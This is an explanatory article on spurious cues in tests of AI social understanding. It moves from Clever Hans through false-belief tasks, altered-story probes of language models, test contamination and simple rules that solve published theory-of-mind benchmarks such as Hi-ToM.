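# Spurious Cues in Tests of AI Social Understanding and Cooperation

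## What a spurious cue is, and why social tests are open to it

A spurious cue is a feature of a test that accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right. A test-taker can score well by following the cue, and so appear to have an ability it may lack. Researchers face this problem whenever they test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for social understanding or cooperation, though the classic case involves a horse.

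### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse whose owner, a Mr. von Osten of Berlin, showed him to the public in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He seemed to add, read numerals, spell words, name the day of the week for a given date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Von Osten believed Hans could do these things, and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who examined the horse in 1904, found no deliberate trickery.

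Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, which he describes in *Clever Hans*. He mainly compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. He alternated the two so that the horse's tiredness or nervousness could not explain a difference. When Hans had to read a number off a card, he got 98% of 42 trials right if the questioner knew the number and 8% of 49 if not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the trials knowing the totals.

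Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used large blinders to find out what. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could certainly see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had misled several observers. Hans strained to see around the edges, and he was right in 72% of the trials where nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Anyone who counted those trials as "not seen" would have wrongly concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

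The cue was the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads gave a barely visible upward jerk, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could make the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

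Even the details of Hans's behavior that had looked most like thought came from the questioner. Von Osten leaned further forward when he had asked for a large number, and the further he leaned, the faster Hans tapped. Admirers had noticed the faster tapping and taken it for intelligence. When the questioner moved his head a fraction too late, Hans gave an answer one too high, which looked like a careless counting mistake.

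### Shortcuts and construct validity

Machine-learning researchers use the word "shortcut" for a rule like this, which earns a high score from spurious cues without the reasoning that the test's designers wanted to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were. Nothing in its training favoured shape over position, and testing it on more pictures with the same layout would not have shown which it was using.

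Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should not credit a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903. The rule is a starting point, and they add that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities. The claim that a machine used a shortcut also needs evidence. Pfungst's case is strong because he showed that Hans failed without help, found the signal, and used it to produce the "answers".

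Hans's arithmetic test lacked construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) for large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report a benchmark score as though it were the capability itself.

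### The false-belief tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use that to predict their behaviour. Psychologists usually test it in children with a false-belief task, which asks what a character with a mistaken belief will think or do.

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes the best-known version of the task. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Children are asked where Sally will look for the chocolate. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while younger children tend to get it wrong.

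The other version uses a misleading container. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, describes a crayon box with sweets inside. The child learns what the box holds and then must say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. In a written version for language models, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out in 1978 why the belief has to be false. If the chocolate is still in the basket, anyone can predict that Sally will look there just by knowing where it is. We can tell whether the predictor is using her belief or the facts only when the two differ.

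In the usual story, the right answer is the place where the object is *not*, so a child can't pass by naming the object's real location. But a child can still pass by using a simpler rule than reasoning about beliefs. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes this rule, which psychologists call perceptual access reasoning. Under the rule, a person who saw what happened will act successfully, and a person who did not will fail. There are only two containers, so if Sally is going to fail to find the chocolate, she must look in the basket, and the child can give that answer without attributing any belief to her.

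Psychologists dispute whether children really do this. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, discuss the strange finding that once children master the false-belief task, they begin to fail control stories in which the character's belief is true. The psychologist William Fabricius takes this as a sign that children between four and six use the access rule and don't yet have a concept of belief. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to Fabricius, argues that they do have the concept, and that the true-belief question confuses them because its answer is so obvious. Psychologists still disagree about what a four-year-old's correct answer to a false-belief task shows, though the first such task dates from 1983.

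Failure is also hard to interpret, because a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Bloom and German also cite a task that doesn't involve beliefs, which three-year-olds fail as well. In it, children have to remember where a marble lies behind a screen while another marble moves about in front of the screen.

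Written stories can add spurious cues. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly answer "kitchen" just because forks are usually there. They also cite a published test item that describes a hard drive's wrong label with the words "yet, confusingly", which lead a reader to expect that somebody will be confused. A child watching a researcher act out a scene with dolls decides what to notice, but the writer of a story has already chosen the details, so every one of them seems to matter. A language model may also have read many stories like Sally's during training and learned how they usually end.

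### Three checks

Three basic checks can tell a shortcut from the ability. Each has a precedent outside theory-of-mind research.

1. Change the cue and keep the right answer. The response should stay the same. The sum of 3 and 4 was still 7 when Pfungst kept his head down until 14, and Hans tapped 14.
2. Keep the cue and change the right answer. The response should change. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20, the same number that this posture produced when 20 was the right answer.
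3. Test on held-out conditions, meaning questions, scenarios or partners that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to go by how common pneumonia was there.

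The mix of items in a test can greatly affect a program's score. Suppose a test has 100 stories about a moved object. In 90 of them, the character misses the move, so the right answer is the first location. In the other 10, the character sees the move, so the right answer is the second. A program that always names the first location scores 90%, and a reader might well conclude that it understands beliefs. If the two kinds of story were equally common, the same program would score 50%.

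Now suppose the stories come in matched pairs, identical except that the character misses the move in one and sees it in the other, and a pair counts only if both answers are right. The program gives both stories in a pair the same answer, but the right answers differ, so it gets exactly one right in every pair and scores 0%.

| How the answer is chosen | 90 missed, 10 seen | 50 missed, 50 seen | Matched pairs, both right |
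|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first location | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Always where the object is now | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| A coin toss between the two | 50% | 50% | 25% on average |
| Perceptual access rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What the character believes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the balanced test, the fixed rules and the coin toss all score about 50%, and only paired scoring distinguishes them. A score well below 25% on pairs is informative, because random guessing would get about 25%. However, paired scoring penalizes occasional mistakes more heavily. A reader who tracks beliefs but has an independent 10% chance of error on each story gets both stories right in only 81% of pairs.

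A check only rules out the shortcuts that its designer thought of. The perceptual access rule, for example, passes everything in the table. To detect it, a researcher needs a different story, such as one in which Anne moves the chocolate while Sally is out and then puts it back. Sally's belief is still true although she missed what happened, so the rule wrongly predicts that her search will fail.

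Ullman objects to average scores for a related reason. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 and then fails on 213 × 261, it would be odd to say it has 99% learned to multiply. The one failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. Ullman argues that failures on slightly altered false-belief stories should carry similar weight.

That is persuasive as long as the altered item is no harder in some other way. If the bag of popcorn is transparent, a model that says Sam expects chocolate may be bad at reasoning about beliefs, or it may have missed that Sam can see the popcorn. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend adding control conditions for each extra demand and comparing models with people's measured scores, rather than assuming people would get everything right.

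### Games have no answer key

Researchers also test social ability with games, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

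With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another available action leaves the player better off whatever the others do. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

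The question about where Sally will look has one correct answer, the basket, but the right move in the game depends on the player's goal and opponent. A player who meets a stranger once and cares only about their own points should defect, while one who wants the largest combined total should cooperate, since mutual cooperation yields 6 points between them and every other outcome yields less.

When the game repeats, the better strategy also depends on the partner. Over ten rounds against a partner who always defects, constant cooperation earns 0 points and constant defection earns 10. Against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, constant cooperation earns 30 and constant defection earns 14.

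Counting cooperative choices does not distinguish these situations. Suppose a language model has picked up a habit of agreeable answers in training and cooperates every time. It gets a perfect cooperation score, even though it would keep giving points to an exploiter until the game ended. Like the program that always names the first location, it scores well without showing the ability being tested. Cooperative competence is the ability to find and achieve mutual gains with varied partners, which sometimes means refusing to cooperate.

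The three checks still work for games, but the researcher has to say beforehand how the choice should vary, given the player's goal. The choice should stay the same if the story around the game changes but the payoffs do not. A player whose goal is to earn points should stop cooperating when cooperation no longer helps them do so, even if the wording is unchanged. For the held-out condition, the researcher can use unfamiliar partners.

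### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind comes from two readings of the question. On the first reading, a model has theory of mind if it reads about somebody's actions and infers the same mental state that people would. On the second, it has to get from the actions to the mental state by the same computation that people use. A lookup table of products could satisfy the first reading for multiplication, but not the second.

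They illustrate the gap with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's or an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer then programs a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, and the engineer claims that either the robot recognises itself or the test was never valid for people.

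The robot's pass doesn't show that it has theory of mind, or that the test is a poor one for children. The robot passed because somebody wrote the answer into it, which is not evidence about how children pass. The same reply applies to the claim that language models must either have theory of mind or discredit the tests that psychologists use with children. A test can be good evidence about one kind of test-taker and poor evidence about another, because its value depends on how else each could plausibly pass.

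How a model reaches its answers matters because a test only samples situations, and two computations that agree on the sample can diverge elsewhere, as position and shape did for the stars and moons. If a model gave human answers in every situation it would ever meet, most users would have little reason to care how it did so.

Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation a system uses, though they accept that any test must record behaviour. One approach they favour is to train a system on one situation and test it on another that follows the same principle. For example, a model might be trained on scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then tested on scenes in which the figure can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, but they must first decide what would count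 as a belief there. Psychologists also disagree about which computation people use. Some think we apply a theory of how minds cause actions, others that we simulate the other person's decision, and others that we read mental states more directly from what we see.

Held-out tests also become less useful with repeated use. Hu and colleagues describe a multiplication program that adds each problem it fails to its lookup table. Its score rises with every round of testing, but it never learns to multiply. A company that keeps updating its model on the questions people send it can unintentionally produce the same effect. Writing new questions helps only briefly, because those go into the model too. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that stay fixed, preferably ones that anybody can download and inspect.

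## False-belief stories with one detail changed

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave false-belief stories to several language models and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. He judged that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children. Later that month Ullman changed small details in the same stories, and GPT-3.5 got the changed versions wrong.

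Kosinski then made his test harder. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had already written his forty tasks by hand so that no model could have memorised them. In the test he published in 2024, each task also included closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions that swap the two objects or places. A model had to get all of these right to solve the task. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 11 models tested, the older ones solved no tasks, two of the GPT-3.5 generation solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly what six-year-olds had managed in earlier studies.

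The stricter scoring probably explains most of the gap between the "nine-year-old" result and the 20% result. It also makes GPT-4's 75% score harder to dismiss, because a program that always repeats the label on the container would pass the false-belief story but fail the matched story in which the character already knows what is inside.

### The transparent bag

Ullman's best-known alteration adds one line to Kosinski's story about a bag of popcorn and removes another.

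| Line | Kosinski's story | Ullman's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bag is full of popcorn | Same |
| 2 | There is no chocolate in it | Same |
| 3 | (no such line) | The bag is clear plastic, so you can see what is inside |
| 4 | The label says "chocolate" | Same |
| 5 | Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before | Same |
| 6 | She cannot see what is inside | Line removed |
| 7 | She reads the label | Same |

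The reader learns from the first two lines what is in the bag. In Kosinski's story, Sam has only the label to go on because of line 6, so she should expect chocolate. In Ullman's version, she can see the popcorn and tell that the label is wrong.

Ullman asked GPT-3.5 to complete a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of, and recorded the probability it gave each possible next word. It gave "chocolate" 99% in the original story and 95% when the bag was transparent.

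GPT-3.5 did better on a second, indirect question, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and the model must say what she loves eating. For the transparent bag, it favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman at first reported an error on this question too, but later found that an accidental double space in his text had flipped the answer to "chocolate". The extra space has no bearing on what Sam can see, so this accident is itself evidence that GPT-3.5's answers depended on irrelevant features.

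Ullman made three other changes to the popcorn story and four to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. When asked where John thinks the cat is in the original version, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "basket", a probability of 98%. Each alteration below makes the original answer wrong.

| Alteration | Old answer | Probability when asked about belief | Probability when asked indirectly |
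|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The basket and box become transparent containers | First container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | Basket | 97% | 74% |
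| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% | 54% |

(For the cat, the indirect question is where the character will look.)

GPT-3.5 preferred the old answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The last row is especially informative because the story hardly changes, which is why Ullman included it. The other alterations add new objects or events. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 answered with near certainty that he thinks it is in the basket. One would expect this from a model that was trained on many stories like Sally's and has learned to name the place where the object isn't.

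Some of the other items are less clear-cut. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, so neither word is a good completion. The story with the phone call still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even though Mark told him.

### The 183 adversarial items

Ullman tested one model, mostly with one story per alteration. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned his alterations into adversarial probes, items built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Their set has 183 items, 110 about misleading containers and 73 about moved objects. They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's false-belief stories, and for the containers they added true-belief items, in which the label is correct. One author wrote the items and another checked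 them.

The models' accuracy varied widely. On moved-object stories, GPT-4 got 97.5% right when the story was unaltered, 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It got 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them rather than in them. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 18.8% of the transparent items right on the misleading-container stories. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so the models were picking the label fairly consistently, not simply unsure.

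GPT-4 answered 75% of all the questions correctly, but this average obscures its weaker performance on the altered stories. The unaltered stories and the questions about what a container really holds raised the score. GPT-4 got every question right for only 57% of the stories.

Newer models did not always score higher. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% on the transparent moved-object items and 71.4% on the "on" items, where GPT-4 scored 0%. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people seldom write down the obvious, such as that a character who sees an object knows where it is, so a model trained on their writing may lean towards surprising continuations. Second, OpenAI trained the later models to follow instructions helpfully, which may have taught them to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that no longer matters. Neither explanation has been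 tested in an experiment.

### Results published in 2026

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) combined five of Ullman's alterations with five new ones. In one new alteration, Charlie buys green mangos, which then ripen and turn red, but he doesn't know that mangos do this. In another, a known trickster describes what is in a container. They wrote seven basic stories and up to ten altered versions of each, then generated 16 questions for each version, including the basic ones, for a total of 1,088 questions. They tested six publicly downloadable models, all from 2023 or 2024.

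The table shows some of their scores on the main question, about what a character believes.

| Story | Average of six models | Mixtral 8x7B | Vicuna 33B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 92.9% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Character cannot understand the label | 35.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
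| Character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 92.9% |
| Unrelated details added | 66.7% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 100% |

Mixtral's first two scores almost exactly match those of a program that always gives the false-belief answer, which would score 100% on the unaltered stories and 0% with a transparent container. Vicuna did badly on the unaltered stories and better with the transparent container, as a model would if it tended to name what is really there. Its higher score on the altered story is therefore poor evidence that it understood transparency.

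These percentages are based on 14 or fewer answers for each model and alteration. For Llama 3 with a transparent container, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 67%, so its accuracy clearly fell from 100%, but we can't tell whether it did worse than a coin toss. The score also depends heavily on which questions are included. Llama 3 got 88.5% right on the same transparent-container stories across all 16 kinds of question, which include easy ones about what is really in the container.

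Nickel and colleagues also asked the models to write down the character's belief after each sentence before answering. This raised the average score on unaltered stories from 67.2% to 89.6%, but the average across all stories, altered and unaltered, rose only from 49.9% to 53.8%. It raised scores on stories with the trickster and lowered them when the character had to infer a gift from what her parents knew she liked.

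Newer "reasoning" models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four of them: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. All five set-ups scored 100% on ordinary Sally-Anne stories. The researchers then wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, one per alteration, with two questions each and half marks for partly correct answers. The averages below separate the two alterations that caused the most errors.

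| Model | Five other alterations (10 questions) | Transparent or "on" moved-object stories (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% |

The first column includes a see-through shoe box of toys labelled "nike shoes", the counterpart of Ullman's popcorn bag. Claude with reasoning, GPT-5 and R1 all got full marks on it. By 2025, the alteration that had made Ullman's paper famous no longer made the leading models fail, at least in this version. Reasoning seems to have helped, since Claude did worse without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, writes a label on it and then reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake expects shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

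The zeros in the second column are harder to interpret. In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room, and the story says he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, where the flower is in plain view. But Ullman stated that John looks around the room, and this story doesn't say that Adu does. A reader could reasonably think the question is about the moment Adu walks in, before he has noticed anything, and answer "the chest".

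Claude's summary of its reasoning gives no sign of that reading, though. It lists the events, calls the story a classic false-belief task, and concludes that Adu will look on the chest, without considering whether he would see the flower. De Haan and colleagues propose that a person pictures the room and sees the answer at once, while a model has to derive it from words in several steps. They don't think the models were just matching a familiar pattern. But they used only one story per alteration, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

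Babarczy and colleagues varied how much help a story gave the reader while keeping its answer the same. They used the Strange Stories, a test for older children and adults that asks why somebody said or did something. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, so he tells the truth. One version removed repeated clues, such as the statement that the captors expect a lie. Another added two irrelevant facts. The study had 34 basic stories, only eight of them about mental states, and compared five models with 30 university students.

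Removing clues lowered the scores of the three smallest models most. For Google's Gemma 2, it cut the odds of a higher score to about an eighth. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, had no statistically reliable decline in either version. The students coped with fewer clues, but the added facts cut their odds of a higher score to about a third. No model was reliably more affected by these facts than the students were. The additions may not have been as irrelevant as the researchers intended. The tank story, for example, adds that the prisoner has a serious concussion, which might well explain why he gives away his army's position.

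### What a failed story shows

Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind, but allowed that some of its errors might come from a poor grasp of scenes or spatial relations. Hu and colleagues develop this objection, arguing that adversarial items can shift a test from theory of mind towards general reasoning. Shapira and colleagues concede that the transparent-container story requires some knowledge of physics, which a blind baby might also lack.

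Pi and colleagues tested the objection on 14 transparent-container stories from the adversarial set. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She is delighted, and the model must say what she loves eating. To answer "ice cream", a reader has to infer that the contents are visible, that Anna looks at them when she reads the label, and that she recognises what she sees. The researchers wrote these steps into the stories one at a time. If a model was failing because it missed a step, supplying that step should help. They collected 20 answers per story, or 280 for each version.

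| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
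| She then looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Stating that people can see into the container made no difference, so the errors are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the word "transparent". Most of GPT-4's gain came from stating that Anna recognises the contents. The controls in the last two rows show that a longer story, or any mention of Anna's mind, accounts for only part of the gain.

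The result counts against the idea that GPT-4 could only match familiar stories. The added sentence didn't make the story more like Kosinski's originals or name the ice cream, but GPT-4 used it to reach the right answer nearly every time. However, Pi and colleagues argue that knowing that people recognise what they look at is itself part of theory of mind. This seems right, because the standard story depends on the same link between seeing and knowing. Sally's belief is false only because she didn't see the chocolate move. A model that answers correctly only when told that Anna recognises the ice cream has a gap in its social understanding, though a much narrower one than having no theory of mind.

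Asking about the other character adds less to the story than any other alteration, yet GPT-4 scored only 68.8% on such items in the adversarial set, compared with 97.5% on unaltered stories. The older text-davinci-002 had scored 93.8% on the same items, so extra demands can't account for all of GPT-4's errors. By contrast, the six models that Nickel and colleagues tested averaged slightly higher on questions about the other character than on unaltered stories.

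In a study published in 2024, James Strachan and others gave altered stories to people, who also did relatively poorly with the transparent container, according to Pi and colleagues. Failing an item that adults fail cannot show that a test-taker lacks theory of mind. Adults might be skimming, or they might assume that a writer who mentions a label wants them to use it. Most studies of models have no human scores for comparison. Shapira and colleagues relied on their own judgement of the right answers, as did de Haan and colleagues, and Nickel and colleagues list the missing human scores among the limits of their work.

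If a model passes the original story but fails a fair alteration, its success on the original was not due to a reliable general ability. To conclude that it has no such ability, a researcher would also need the human scores and control conditions that Hu and colleagues recommend.

### Altered stories as training data

A pass can also mislead, because Ullman's alterations have been public since 2023 and any company that trains a model on internet text may have trained it on them. Ullman described how to generate more alterations but declined to supply a program for it, because a model could learn from enough examples to cover most new cases without acquiring the principle. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for probably having made their work harder already. Others have since built programs that write belief stories automatically, including ExploreToM.

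Companies sometimes train models on test items. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training had included material from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. They also found that, across six sets of social questions, models tended to do best on the oldest sets. Models may have had more chances to train on those, or researchers may have made the later sets harder. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without access to the training data.

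Researchers usually try to prevent models from recalling test items by writing new stories, as Kosinski's assistant and de Haan and colleagues did. A model can't have memorised the text of a new story, but its training data may still include the same plot. Two of Kosinski's stories, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and the other about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files", match almost sentence for sentence. When Shapira and colleagues used moved-object stories that left out or repeated some of the usual events, GPT-4 scored 52%, compared with 87% on Kosinski's. In another of their examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A and is still in the room when Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move.

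A strong bias toward false-belief answers can even look like progress if only the false-belief questions are counted. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others, who used reworded Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini got 99.5% and 28.5%. The older GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones. Much of the reasoning models' huge gain over GPT-4o on false-belief questions may be a shift from one default answer to the other.

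However, training on Ullman's paper doesn't easily explain the 2025 models' scores. He published all eight alterations together, so a model that had learned his answers should have passed the transparent and "on" versions of the moved-object story along with the rest. Training on container stories in general could still have raised the scores. To limit such training, Nickel and colleagues plan to give their questions only to researchers who ask for them.

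## Simple rules that solve published theory-of-mind tests

Ullman suspected a shortcut and wrote new stories to expose it. Other researchers take a published test and look for a simple rule that answers it. If a few lines of code that contain nothing about beliefs can score 95%, a language model's 95% on the same test is weak evidence that the model reasons about beliefs.

*Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) traces the history of tests that a program writes from templates back to 2018, when Aida Nematzadeh and others published ToM-bAbi, a set of stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. A year later, Matthew Le and others objected that such formulaic stories made a flawed test, especially for models trained on them. They published ToMi, which added irrelevant sentences and shuffled the order of events. ToMi had weaknesses too, and de Haan and colleagues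 mention a later, harder version meant to remove possible spurious cues. In 2023, Hi-ToM added more characters and containers, and FANToM replaced stories with conversations, but simple rules still do well on parts of both.

### Nested beliefs and a rule about who left

Hi-ToM tests nested beliefs. A question about what Ben thinks is first-order, a question about what Ana thinks Ben thinks is second-order, and Hi-ToM goes up to fourth-order. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program builds each story. Five characters enter a room where an object is in a container. One at a time, each either moves the object or leaves it alone, then goes out. A story has one to three such rounds, and in half the stories the characters afterwards make false claims about where the object is. Every story comes with a list of assumptions, including that characters see everything that happens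 until they leave. There are 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 6.7% of the time, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026).

The Hi-ToM benchmark (He et al.) prevents one kind of shortcut. In ToMi, the right answer was always one of only two containers. In Hi-ToM, each quarter of the story contains between 19% and 29% of the right answers, so a program can't do well by always naming the last container. GPT-4 got about 59% of the questions right in 2023, and it did worse as the nesting of beliefs got deeper.

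In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Hi-ToM that scored over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones, which ought to be easier. They checked the test by hand and found a rule: answer with the place where the object was when the character named first in the question left. They report that this rule scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions.

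Here is an invented story of the same kind. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are in a kitchen, and a key is in the drawer. Ana leaves. Ben moves the key to a jar and leaves. Cleo moves it to a tin and leaves.

Where does Ana think Ben thinks Cleo thinks the key is? We can answer by reasoning about beliefs. Ana last saw the key in the drawer, with Ben and Cleo present, and she doesn't know about the later moves, so she thinks Ben thinks Cleo thinks it is in the drawer. The rule ignores Ben and Cleo and gives the same answer because the key was in the drawer when Ana left.

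Other questions about the same story show when the rule should fail.

| Where does ... | Key's place when the outermost character left | Key's place when the first of those named left | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana think Ben thinks Cleo thinks it is? | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Ben think Cleo thinks it is? | Jar | Jar | Jar |
| Ben think Ana thinks it is? | Jar | Drawer | Drawer |
| Cleo think Ben thinks Ana thinks it is? | Tin | Drawer | Drawer |

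Cleo saw Ana leave while the key was still in the drawer, and she knows that Ben saw Ana leave too. The rule fails whenever the object moves after an inner character leaves and before the outermost one leaves.

This should happen often in Hi-ToM, because the program picks the characters in a question at random. If each of the five characters has an even chance of moving the object, and the object never returns to a place it has left, the rule would get about 65% of second-order questions and 43% of fourth-order questions right. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 99%, so Zhong and colleagues may have worded the rule loosely. A rule that uses whichever of the named characters left first, as in the table's third column, would always be right in single-round stories without false claims, and may be closer to the one they scored.

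That version is harder to dismiss as a spurious cue, because it follows from the test's assumptions. If everyone sees everything until they leave and learns nothing afterwards, the first departure determines what the whole chain of people can share. Someone who understands beliefs could work this out and use the rule to save effort. But a program can apply the rule without representing anyone's beliefs, just as a child can pass the Sally-Anne task with the perceptual access rule. The rule would fail on a story in which Ana watches the kitchen through a window after she leaves.

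### How the audit works

Zhong and colleagues then audited eight theory-of-mind datasets. Their main check has five steps.

1. They draw a small sample of questions with answers, balanced across types of question, depths of nesting and right answers.
2. They ask a language model to study the sample and propose shortcuts, such as "choose the longest option" or "name the last container mentioned".
3. They turn each proposal into a short program that applies the rule and learns nothing.
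4. They run the program on other questions from the same dataset, which the language model did not see when it proposed the rule.
5. They flag the dataset if any rule beats the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test makes luck an unlikely explanation.

They repeat the process several times. A rule flags a test if it beats the baseline by 20 points. The baseline is the score from random guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A rule therefore needs to score about 27% to flag Hi-ToM, which has 15 options, and 70% to flag a balanced test with two. This makes tests with high baselines harder to flag. If 85% of the answers to a yes-or-no test were "yes", a rule would need to score 105%, so no rule could flag the test, even though a program that always answers "yes" would score 85%.

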